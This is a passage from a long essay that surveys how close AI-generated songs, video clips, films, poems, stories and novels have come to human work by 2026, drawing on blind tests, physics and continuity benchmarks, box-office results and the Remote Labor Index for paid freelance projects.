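AI songs went from crude, with Jukebox in 2020, to nearly indistinguishable from human ones in four or five years. They reached parity in 2024 if the three judges who missed most of Udio's songs were typical, and by mid-2025 at the latest if the test is the random pairs in the Brazilian experiment. They hadn't quite reached it even then on the stricter test of similar pairs with lyrics, where listeners scored 75 percent.

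How far songs lagged behind pictures depends on the kind of picture. Generated faces went from blurry in 2014 to convincing by about 2019, and Nightingale and Farid's test confirmed this in 2022, so songs were three to six years behind. Faces are a narrow subject, though, and sketches, watercolours and oil paintings made from written prompts came close to parity for the general public only in 2024, at most about a year before songs did.

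## Video: convincing clips, unfinished films

Suppose the café owner now wants a ten-second video for her website. The cat wakes up, jumps off the books and knocks the teapot off the table, and the video ends with a close-up of the cat looking pleased. At 24 frames per second, that is 240 pictures. The best image models could make almost any one of them look good, but in a video the frames also have to fit together. There must still be seven books after the cat passes in front of them, the teapot must fall realistically, and the cat in the close-up must be the same cat.

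Someone who judged the frames one at a time would miss most mistakes of this kind. If a book vanishes halfway through a clip, every frame still shows a good pile of books, whether there are seven or six. A teapot takes about 0.4 seconds, or nine frames, to fall from a table 75 centimetres high. Because it speeds up as it falls, it should cover only a quarter of the distance in the first half of that time. If it falls at a constant speed instead, each frame still looks right on its own.

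Most video generators are diffusion models that remove noise from a compressed version of the whole clip at once, which helps neighbouring frames match. But their training rewards clips that look right without checking forces or contact, which *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) suggests is one reason for physical errors. Online video is also full of familiar movements and cinematic cuts but has few clear views of one object acting on another.

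### From silent seconds to half a minute with sound

The text-to-video systems of 2022 included Meta's Make-A-Video and Google's Imagen Video and Phenaki. Phenaki could already make videos more than two minutes long, but the objects in them weren't stable. In November 2022 the blogger behind Nintil pointed out that in clips from the two Google systems, a bear's eyes and a ship's sails wobbled or disappeared and reappeared.

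The table shows what some well-known systems have produced in a single run since then. The figures up to 2025 come from Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*. Those for 2026 come from ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) and an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*.

| Year | System | Clip length | Picture | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
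| 2022 | Imagen Video | A few seconds | High definition | No |
| 2023 | Stable Video Diffusion | 2–4 seconds | Up to 1024 × 576 | No |
| 2025 | Google's Veo 3 | About 8 seconds | Up to 1080p | Yes, with lip-synced speech |
| 2026 | ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 | 30 seconds | Up to 4K (Kling) | Yes |

At the same frame rate, a 30-second clip in 4K has about a hundred times as many pixels as four seconds from Stable Video Diffusion. The change is also easy to see in two clips on the blog One Useful Thing, both made from the prompt "otter on a plane using wifi on a computer". The first is from Runway's Gen-3 alpha in July 2024, and the second, which has a soundtrack, is from Veo 3 less than a year later.

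*Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that by November 2026, buyers expected built-in sound and clips of 15 to 30 seconds. Users of Seedance 2.5 can extend a clip to several minutes and supply up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 sound recordings for it to follow. The top-ranked model changes often. Runway (2025) announced in December 2025 that its Gen-4.5 was first in the Artificial Analysis ranking, which is based on blind votes. In November 2026, DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* reported that Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash had reached the top of two lists on Arena, another ranking site. OpenAI had shut down its video generator, Sora, about six months earlier.

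### Can viewers tell?

These rankings only compare models with each other, so they can't show whether AI clips pass for filmed ones. Sarfraz and colleagues showed 36 silent clips, half of them real, to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video. Viewers could replay each clip as often as they liked. They recognised as AI 79 percent of the clips that an open model had made by animating a still image, but only 43 percent of those that Veo 3 had made from a written prompt. They also mistook 36 percent of the real clips for AI. On an equal mix of real and Veo 3 clips, they would have been right about 54 percent of the time, the same as in Pavão's game with photographs.

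That is close to parity, but only six of the clips came from Veo 3, and the designers had generated several versions of each and kept the best. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result with the newer Veo 3.1, with 40 participants answering correctly 78.4 percent of the time.

The choice of scenes probably explains much of the difference. Shi and colleagues chose five-second clips in which something physical happens, and everyone watched each clip twice before answering. In one AI clip, juice pours from a dispenser into a glass, but the liquid level never changes. People mostly watched the stream on the first viewing and paid more attention to the level on the second. A clip that passes as real when seen once on a phone may therefore fail when someone watches it again, as a film editor would.

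Zhang and colleagues asked 16 untrained viewers a narrower question, whether a clip looked physically realistic. Half the clips were real, and the other half were AI clips from scenes that the researchers had selected because the generated versions had clear physical errors. If viewers accept a share r of the real clips and a share g of the AI ones, the share of correct answers is

(1 + r − g) / 2

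Viewers were right only 62 to 69 percent of the time for third-person clips, depending on the generator, and 74 to 81 percent of the time for first-person clips of people working in kitchens. People evidently miss a lot of bad physics even when they are looking for it.

*SynthForensics* (2026) reports that participants who saw synthetic videos of people beside real footage marked only 40 percent of the synthetic clips as fake. But on two preference questions, they favoured the synthetic clip only 27 and 24 percent of the time.

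### Physics within a shot, continuity between shots

Experts who can slow a clip down find many more errors. Zhang and colleagues had 90 people with science or engineering degrees examine more than 12,000 clips from five generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast. Two experts checked each clip, and a third settled disagreements. The experts found at least one physical error in 83.3 percent of the third-person clips and 93.5 percent of the first-person ones. Kling 2.5, the best generator for third-person clips, had errors in 73.8 percent of them. All the scenes involved a clear physical process, so ordinary shots of people talking would presumably have fewer errors. Newer versions have replaced several of these models.

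A benchmark from October 2026 includes a more recent one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PVBench*, gave six models 600 prompts and scored the ten-second results on 46 aspects. For most of the physical aspects, software tracks the objects, estimates quantities such as size and speed, and checks them against physical laws. Seedance 2.5 came first overall, with these scores out of 100:

| What the score covers | Seedance 2.5 |
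|---|---|
| Following the prompt | 92.2 |
| Plausible behaviour and cause and effect | 83.3 |
| Picture quality and smoothness | 68.4 |
| Motion and objects that persist | 55.6 |
| Geometry and space | 52.2 |
| Materials, light and heat | 47.2 |
| Forces, momentum and energy | 30.0 |

Wan 2.1, an open model from 2025, scores 64.8 for following the prompt, 27 points below Seedance, and 24.8 for forces, momentum and energy, only 5 points below. Still images show a similar gap between following instructions and getting the physics right.

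Chen and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that 30 percent of the clips were correct. The published ranking contains only models, and filmed footage might lose points too, because momentum is hard to estimate from a flat picture. Still, the measurements agree fairly well with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.84 in one comparison. An AI judge that rated the physics directly gave full marks 74 percent of the time, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.14. Physics scores from such judges may therefore be much too high.

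Continuity between shots is a separate problem because a film consists of many short shots, which the model usually has to make in several runs. *GroundShot* (2026) describes how characters, objects and places drift away from their first appearance as the number of shots grows. To counter this, it generates the most useful reference shots first, checks them, and stores pictures of each character and object to copy in later shots.

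*PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested video systems on 1,000 sequences with an average of 5.3 shots. ByteDance's Seedance came first, scoring 0.98 out of 1 for visual quality but 0.67 for keeping a person's identity across shots and 0.56 for natural changes of facial expression. A research system called ShotStream had the highest visual quality score, 0.99, but came seventh of the nine systems that received a separate prompt for each shot. It scored only 0.38 for matching the text.

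The facial score is the least reliable of these. When human experts preferred one sequence to another, the automatic grader matched their preference on facial movement only 65 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. The identity score measures similarity, and even a real actor looks somewhat different from shot to shot. But testers at DoNews also complain that a lead character's face can change completely from one shot to the next.

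The head of Kunlun Tech, a Chinese company that runs drama platforms, said in August 2026 that the industry had solved character consistency, long storytelling and visual continuity. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and he may mean only that the results are good enough for his customers, which is a lower standard.

### Films made with AI

The longest well-documented AI film is *Odysseus: The Fall*, a two-and-a-half-hour version of the *Odyssey* that the AI studio Fountain 0 released in September 2026. According to gen-ai.news' *The 2.5-hour AI-generated Odyssey movie is 2.5 hours too long* (2026), the studio's cofounder Ash Koosha did almost everything himself, including writing, directing, composing the score and lending his likeness to the hero. Critics found it well below basic cinematic standards.

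Far more people worked on *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film by Zack London. It opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026, and a wider release is due in January. AI made every image, but *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026) reports that the voices and music are human and that the crew numbered about 31. London says the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year. If all 31 did so, the film took about 97,000 hours of human work. Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) describes the film as a set of vignettes, which probably helped, since fewer characters have to look the same throughout. Early reviews were mixed, according to *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026).

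*Sanxingdui*, the first fully AI-made feature with a permit for Chinese cinemas, earned about 1.42 million yuan ($213,000) in its first week, less than a tenth of its estimated budget (Chen, 2026, *Chinese and Elon Musk-linked AI films stumble at box office*). By then cinemas were filling 0.2 percent of the seats at its screenings. One filmgoer said the film had a heavy "AI flavor" and a fragmented plot.

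It isn't clear how much of this is due to the video models. Koosha wrote his own script, and a weak plot would ruin a film with real actors too. Audiences also knew that AI had made these films, which may have counted against them, as AI labels do with pictures. Cheap production may also matter, because a director who needs a studio's money has to persuade someone that the story is worth filming, and Koosha didn't have to.

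AI video does much better in short dramas, serials watched on phones in episodes of a few minutes. In 新华网's *融资密集落地 AI视频大模型竞速商业化* (2026), an executive says AI has cut the cost of making a drama from 300,000–500,000 yuan to 30,000–50,000. Kunlun says its AI drama platforms earn more than $700 million a year at the current rate. These are the companies' own figures, but they suggest that many viewers will accept AI video if the story is simple and the episodes are short.

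### The five-year question

The blogger behind Nintil asked in 2022 whether there would be a "Hollywood-tier blockbuster movie within the next 5 years", which gives filmmakers until November 2027. A two-hour film has about 172,800 frames. If each frame is good with probability p, independently of the others, a 90 percent chance that all of them are good requires

p^172,800 ≥ 0.9

and so p must be above 0.999999. The blogger thought models were far from that, while conceding that frames aren't independent and that a filmmaker could retry and tolerate a few bad ones.

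Retries multiply the number of clips a filmmaker needs. Suppose the film has 1,440 five-second shots and only one clip in six is free of physical errors, as Zhang and colleagues found for third-person scenes. The filmmaker would then need about 8,640 clips, which would take 12 hours to watch. The testers at DoNews spent 100 yuan on a handful of clips. If each clip costs 20 yuan, the whole set would cost about 173,000 yuan ($26,000), less than 1 percent of the estimated budget of *Sanxingdui*.

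Physical errors alone therefore can't be what stops people from making a good AI film. The calculation leaves out whether each clip matches the ones before it and whether the scene was worth making. Someone has to judge both for every shot, which was probably much of the work on *Gods Don't Give Gifts*.

None of these films is Hollywood-tier by ordinary standards, though almost a year remains. The blogger's narrower prediction, that AI would not fully automate filmmaking by 2026, looks right. But the essay predicted that coherence over time would improve only "a bit", and within a single clip, coherence has improved a great deal.

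The essay also suggested having AI build a 3D model of the bear and then animate it, as an animation studio would. The bear's eyes would be part of the model, so they could not disappear. General-purpose AI is starting to make this practical. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can operate 3D programs such as Blender and Unreal Engine. In one experiment, a user gave Astra a single open-ended instruction to make a YouTube video about its own release. It did the research, wrote the script, generated a cloned voice and a digital presenter, added music, and edited everything into a video that was ready to post. A video of a presenter talking to a camera is far easier to make than a two-hour story with a cast of characters.

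## Poems, short stories and novels

Poems and novels are both made of words, so writing shows how length affects AI's performance against humans more clearly than film does. In blind tests, readers mostly can't tell short AI poems from human ones. With a page of prose, general readers tend to prefer the AI's work, while trained writers have preferred it only when the model had extra training on one author's books. For novels, researchers have mostly counted plot errors or sampled a few passages, and the rest of the evidence comes from prize juries and publishers.

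### Poems

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published a well-known test of AI poetry in 2024. As *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes, readers correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written a poem only 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 participants each read ten poems. Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky had written five of them, and the other five were ChatGPT 3.5's imitations of different poets. Participants scored every poem on 14 qualities, using a scale from 1 to 7. One group was told that a named poet had written each poem, and another that an AI program had. The third group, of 230 people, got no information about the author and, after rating each poem, guessed whether a person or an AI had written it.

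Chen and colleagues, who had found in Alexander's picture test that people attribute the pictures they like best to humans, also reanalysed the answers of these 230 readers. The readers rated the quality of the AI poems 5.30 on average and that of the human poems 4.18. They called 61 percent of the AI poems human, but only 55 percent of the human ones. Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point they gave it.

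That link is strong enough to explain the whole mistake. A gap of 1.12 points in the ratings corresponds to about 13 percentage points in the share of "human" answers. If readers had liked the AI poems only as much as the human ones, they would have called about 48 percent of them human, compared with 55 percent of the human poems. So they may well have noticed something machine-like about the AI poems, but liked them so much that they guessed wrong anyway. This assumes that liking a poem makes people credit it to a human, which the data can't prove. But the reasons readers gave in the first experiment fit that assumption. Those who mentioned things like beauty, emotion or meaning had answered "human" 90 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for those who called a poem something like generic or soulless.

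The preference for AI is much clearer here than in the picture test, where it was 3.5 percentage points. It's also larger than the effect of a label. Readers who believed that named poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than readers who believed an AI program had, so labeling the AI poems correctly might not have erased their whole lead. But the lead may have more to do with the human poems than with the AI ones. Chaucer and Eliot are difficult on a first reading, and neither was writing to please a stranger who had ten poems to read.

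Two small tests used readers who knew more about literature. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates read poems by established poets and by a model writing as "Naomi Efron". *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) used 16 judges who knew English poetry.

| Test | Readers | Human poems called human | AI poems called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery, 2024 | 230 who had no information about the author | 55% | 61% |
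| *Creating a digital poet* | 50 humanities students and graduates | 54% | 52% |
| *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* | 16 with knowledge of poetry | 43% | 54% |

Sixteen judges are too few to show that experts do worse than chance, but their expertise evidently didn't help much. Results for haiku are similar. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), AI and human haiku got largely similar ratings, and both did best on fluency, coherence and sounding like haiku. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, describes an earlier experiment in which readers found haiku written by AI with some human intervention the most beautiful.

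Parity is therefore well established for short poems. These tests don't show that AI writes as well as Dickinson, since most of the readers weren't poets or critics, and none had the time a difficult poem requires.

### A page of prose

Experts judged AI prose much more harshly. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had ten creative writers apply 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity to 48 stories. According to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), stories by successful professional authors passed three to ten times as many tests as the AI stories did.

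For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to compete with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of an acclaimed author, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. Writers and models got the same instructions, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain.

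In a second round, the researchers gave GPT-4o further training, usually called fine-tuning, on the complete works of one author at a time:

1. They bought the books of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage.
3. For each author, they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn these descriptions back into the author's own words.
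4. Each copy then wrote one new passage from the description of a passage that they had kept out of its training.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared AI and human passages without knowing which was which. Nobody judged their own work. The paper gives the results as odds ratios, which can sound more dramatic than they are. A ratio of 8.16 for experts judging style doesn't mean that they chose the AI eight times as often. It compares the odds that readers choose the AI passage with the odds that they choose the human one, so if they choose the AI a share p of the time, the ratio is

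(p / (1 − p))²

and 8.16 corresponds to 74 percent. The table converts all eight ratios.

| How often readers chose the AI passage | Prompting only | After fine-tuning on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

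*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports larger margins among the experts. They preferred human writing in 82.7 percent of cases when the AI was prompted, and AI writing in 62 percent after it was fine-tuned. These are probably majority votes, since three experts judged each pair and 82.7 percent corresponds to 124 of the 150 pairs. Majority voting makes a preference look stronger than it is in the individual judgments.

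Experts and general readers also gave different reasons. General readers mostly said that a passage flowed well, was easier to follow or moved them. Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the inner life of the characters, and how imagery and syntax served the meaning. Experts agreed with each other moderately well, while general readers hardly agreed. Their agreement on the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 57 percent therefore reflects a slight overall preference among readers with very different tastes.

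Fine-tuning seems to have helped by removing the habits that experts dislike. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, caught 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose a passage the more strongly Pangram flagged it as AI. Clichés explained about a sixth of that link before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. In interviews, many of the experts who had unknowingly chosen AI passages said they no longer trusted their own taste.

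This is strong evidence in that readers rated the AI's writing above the humans' for 28 of the 30 authors, even though each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage and nobody picked the best of many. But the human writers were imitating someone else from 20 samples, while the model had trained on everything the author had published. Nobody asked readers whether the AI's imitation of Atwood was better than Atwood's own writing. The detailed instructions also specified what would happen in the passage, and deciding that is a large part of a writer's job. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned 2024 model could beat promising young writers at a bounded task.

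Newer models presumably need less help. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a writing tool built with professional writers, lists the writers' complaints about plain model output, such as clichés, missing subtext and predictable, moralising endings. But it also says that the apparent skill of new models is improving. In a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI's.

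Knowing the author may matter less for stories than for poems or pictures. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers rated short stories 4.72 on average when they were labeled as human-written, 4.52 when labeled as AI-written and 4.37 when unlabeled. These differences could be due to chance. With roughly 250 readers in all, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as the label effect on poems.

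### Longer stories and novels

At about 5,000 words, AI stories differ from human ones in their plots as well as their sentences. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write a prompt that could have produced each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of the five, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time. Using only the answers about plot and structure, a classifier separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100. The AI stories tended to explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot. The human ones jumped around more in time, left the hero's choices morally ambiguous, and had surprises that changed the meaning of earlier scenes.

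Many readers like a tidy plot, so none of this makes the AI stories worse. The human stories had also passed an editor, while the models wrote from a bare prompt. Someone who asked for flashbacks and an ambiguous ending would probably get them. But the classifier did just as well on stories whose style had been edited, so the pattern was hard to remove by polishing.

Another way to judge long stories is to count contradictions. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked a range of models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had an AI judge look for errors such as a character whose name changes. Most of the errors concerned facts and timelines. GPT-5 averaged 0.11 errors per 10,000 words. GPT-4o averaged 0.71, although none of its stories was longer than 3,000 words.

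Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, extended this test to novels of 100,000 words. Their system has a model write an outline and then one chapter at a time. After each chapter, the model updates its notes on three things:

- the characters, including where they are and what they want, know and own
- past events that the outline doesn't mention but that may matter later
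- promises that the story has not yet kept, such as an unexplained clue

The model starts each chapter with the outline and these notes, and can look up earlier chapters if it needs to. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge found 6.8 contradictions per 10,000 words in the shortest stories and 7.2 in the novels. When the model instead rewrote a plain summary after each chapter, the rate rose from 6.7 in the shortest stories to 9.4 in the novels. Good notes seem to keep long stories about as consistent as short ones. A novel written with such notes by a DeepSeek model cost about $1.30.

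At that rate, a finished novel has nearly 70 contradictions, but this can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 0.11 per 10,000 words because the two papers used different judges. Using Li and colleagues' counting method, GPT-5.6 Luna's 10,000-word stories have about 50 times as many errors as GPT-5's, even when the model writes them in one go. A newer model is very unlikely to be 50 times worse, so the second judge must be far stricter or raise far more false alarms. Neither paper gives a score for human novels, which contain mistakes too. We can therefore learn from the trend with length but not from the number of errors.

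Wan and Chen's judge also rated writing quality and gave GPT-5.6 Luna about 9.2 out of 10 at every length. A judge that gives nearly everything a 9 can't show how a novel compares with human ones. People also have trouble judging book-length writing. For *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), volunteers rated ten AI-written books, averaging 49,000 words, from five passages each, and the raters' agreement was only 0.17. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) also relied on five passages per book, with two raters for each. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) used AI editors to judge 100-page stories, and people checked a sample of the editors' comments.

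Prize juries and publishers do read whole books, though not under controlled conditions. The clearest success for AI is a Japanese web novel. According to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, it won the grand prize and the readers' award in a 2025 fantasy contest, and its author said AI had produced the large majority of it. The publisher, AlphaPolis, later cancelled the print edition.

Japan's Hoshi award for short stories allows entrants to use AI. In 2026 its organisers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries as partly AI-made, and three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. If AI-assisted stories were no more likely to win than others, the chance of at least three such winners would be about 4 percent. But one of the three had apparently used AI just to name a fictional disease, so the result is weak evidence about prose that AI writes itself.

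The most prominent case is still unresolved. CNN's *France’s prestigious Goncourt prize drops novel after author accused of using AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, removed a bestselling novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien from its longlist after he was accused of using AI to write it. Orélien denies this, and in Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations* he calls the campaign against him racially motivated and promises to prove that he wrote the book. His Canadian publisher dropped him in October. Yu writes that an outside review had reportedly found signs of AI in the working files, but that the publisher still didn't know how much AI he had used. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that the German edition is cancelled too. Depending on whether AI wrote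 much of the book, the case shows either that AI can help produce a literary bestseller or that readers can easily suspect a human author of using it. Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, describes another writer whom the organisers of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize investigated, cleared and then named overall winner.

AI's output of cheap fiction is easier to document. Entangled Text cites Coral Hart's claim that she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, or about four a week, under 21 pen names. Russell and colleagues report that Pangram flagged nearly 20 percent of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated. The true share could be higher if many authors use fine-tuned models, whose output Pangram almost never caught in Chakrabarty's experiment. As with songs on Deezer, these numbers don't show how many people read or enjoy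 the books.

### The same story for everyone

Someone who reads a single AI story can't tell that the model would have given other people nearly the same one. Image benchmarks don't measure this repetition either, but writing researchers have studied it by comparing groups of works. For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, along with human stories of 200 to 300 words written for each prompt. They gave the same prompts to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Readers then saw one story and chose which of two others told a more similar story.

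When the first story was by a model, readers chose a different model's story over a human's 91 percent of the time. When the first story was by a human, they chose a model's story over another human's 73 percent of the time. The second figure comes from only 11 sets of stories, but an automatic comparison of many more sets gave a similar result, with the human story winning 31 percent of the time.

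It may seem odd that a human story resembles a machine's more than another human's. The arithmetic of averages offers an explanation. Suppose each story is a point on a map, and human stories scatter around a centre with variance σ². Then the average squared distance is

between two human stories: 2σ²  between a human story and the centre: σ²

so a story at the centre is closer to each human story than they are to one another. Thennal and Hatzel similarly conclude that the leading models converge on a "mean" story. A story like that can hold its own against any single human story and still make for a dull shelf.

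Other evidence of sameness is weaker than it first looked. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. They called this general sameness an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found many clusters instead of two. Time was also one of the least varied of 12 topics. They object that Jiang's team compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ more, and did not ask any people for metaphors.

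But Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found a lot of repetition. A river appears in 80.5 percent of their 750 answers. People might often say "river" too, but probably not that often. Thennal and Hatzel's test also avoids the main objections, because it compares models with people who answered the same prompts.

The sameness extends to poetic form and to other creative tasks. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* describes a comparison of 5,760 GPT poems with 3,874 human ones, in which the GPT poems repeatedly used rhyme, four-line stanzas and the word "we". *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) reports that models from different companies gave more similar answers to creativity tests than a group of people did.

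Researchers disagree about whether users can fix this. Thennal and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid, or making their word choices more random, hardly helped. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by changing the prompt. Both may be right, since it's easier to ask for an unusual metaphor than for an unusual plot. Users also bring their own ideas, so a writer with a strange premise will get a stranger story than a test with one fixed prompt suggests.

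### Why the top of the range may be hard to pass

Writing takes longer to judge than pictures because reading is slow. Players of Pavão's picture game took about seven seconds per image, while a 100,000-word novel takes almost seven hours to read at 250 words a minute. Confirming a preference as slight as the 57 percent among Chakrabarty's general readers takes about 200 comparisons, which means 12 hours of reading for pairs of 450-word passages and about 2,700 hours for pairs of novels. Companies can therefore collect far fewer human ratings of novels than of pictures, and a user who generates twenty novels would need weeks to read them and pick the best.

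AI judges read much faster than people, but so far they aren't reliable enough to replace them. Wan and Chen noticed that the number of errors their judge reported per word fell by about 40 percent when stories grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and again at 100,000, even though the writing hadn't improved. The judge was missing errors, so they had it check only the last 10,000 words against everything before. Fine-tuning on books is a better way to reduce the cost of ratings. It needs no new ones, because the books already reflect the judgment of their authors and editors. This helps a model reach the level of the authors it copies, but it's less clear how the model would surpass them.

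The quality of a long work also depends on how well distant parts fit together. A story with 10 chapters has 45 pairs of chapters that could clash, and one with 40 has 780. Wan and Chen's results suggest that a model with good notes can keep chapters consistent, but a consistent novel can still be boring. The surprises that Russell and colleagues found in human stories depend on the writer planting something early that only makes sense later. A model can plan this in an outline, and Wan and Chen's list of unkept promises is meant to help, but counting contradictions doesn't measure how well the model does it.

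The third difficulty is that training on average ratings can reward familiar writing. Suppose ten readers all give a conventional story 7 out of 10, while three give a strange one 10 and the other seven give it 5. The conventional story has the higher average, 7 to 6.5, although no reader gave it top marks. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) provides some evidence that this happens. Readers compared ten prize-winning flash fictions with GPT-4o stories on the same premises, and they recognised the AI stories as kitsch even when they liked them better. Among the models that Thennal and Hatzel tested, the most varied stories came from a version of the open model OLMo that had not yet been trained on preferences.

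That is one small model, and Thennal and Hatzel cite other research in which this kind of training made writing more novel. Companies could also train on expert ratings, or reward stories that a few readers love. Image models face the same pressure towards the average, so that pressure alone can't explain why writing would be harder. It may matter more in a novel, because readers spend hours with one and have time to tire of the familiar. But many readers of romance and fantasy want familiar plots, and the AlphaPolis contest suggests that AI can already please them with long stories.

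## Paid creative projects from brief to delivery

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete paid freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. The best system completed 6 of 240 projects in October 2025 and 99 in November 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built the test with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models. The test is much closer to the café owner's second request than blind tests or single-image benchmarks are, because the AI has to deliver finished files that someone could use.

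### How the test works

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected most of the projects by paying freelancers on the hiring site Upwork for copies of work they had already done. They started with 550 projects and kept 240, in 23 fields including 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files the professional worked from, and the work they delivered. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on each project, and the median was 11.5 hours. The average price was $633 and the median was $200.

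In one project, a client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with its rectangular stone swapped for a pointed oval one, plus realistic images of the new design in rose and yellow gold. In another, a tree-care company wants a 60-second animated advertisement and supplies only the voice-over.

An AI agent, a model that can use software and work through a task in many steps, gets the brief and files and has to finish the job alone. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

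The professional scores 100 percent by definition. A second freelancer with the same brief would presumably lose some comparisons, so human level on this test is probably somewhat below 100 percent. The evaluators also know which delivery is the AI's, and people tend to rate pictures lower when they know AI made them. A blind comparison with several professionals might therefore make the AI look a little better.

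The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, which is less reassuring than it sounds. If two people each accepted 3 percent of the work at random, they would agree

0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94 percent

of the time. When almost everything is bad, it's easy to agree. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI deliveries become more complex.

The test is easier than real freelance work in one way. It leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and the professionals supplied complete briefs. The café owner, by contrast, forgot to mention that the painted cat should look like her own. An agent that passed every project in the index might still not ask about a missing detail like that.

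### From 6 projects to 99

The published rates all match whole numbers of projects out of 240.

| Date | Best system | Projects accepted | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's Cowork tool | 10 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% |

The change from 6 projects to 10 could easily be luck, but the later increases are much too large for that. In June 2026, a month before Fable 5's result came out, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who helped create the index, did not expect agents to improve quickly. 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026) reports her view that agents still had trouble understanding the brief, completing every part of the job and fitting the parts together.

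That result was initially 16.1 percent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before the evaluation was complete. If the model had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6 percent. The current 15.8 percent matches 38 of 240 projects, so the testers probably ran the missing ones later and accepted three of them.

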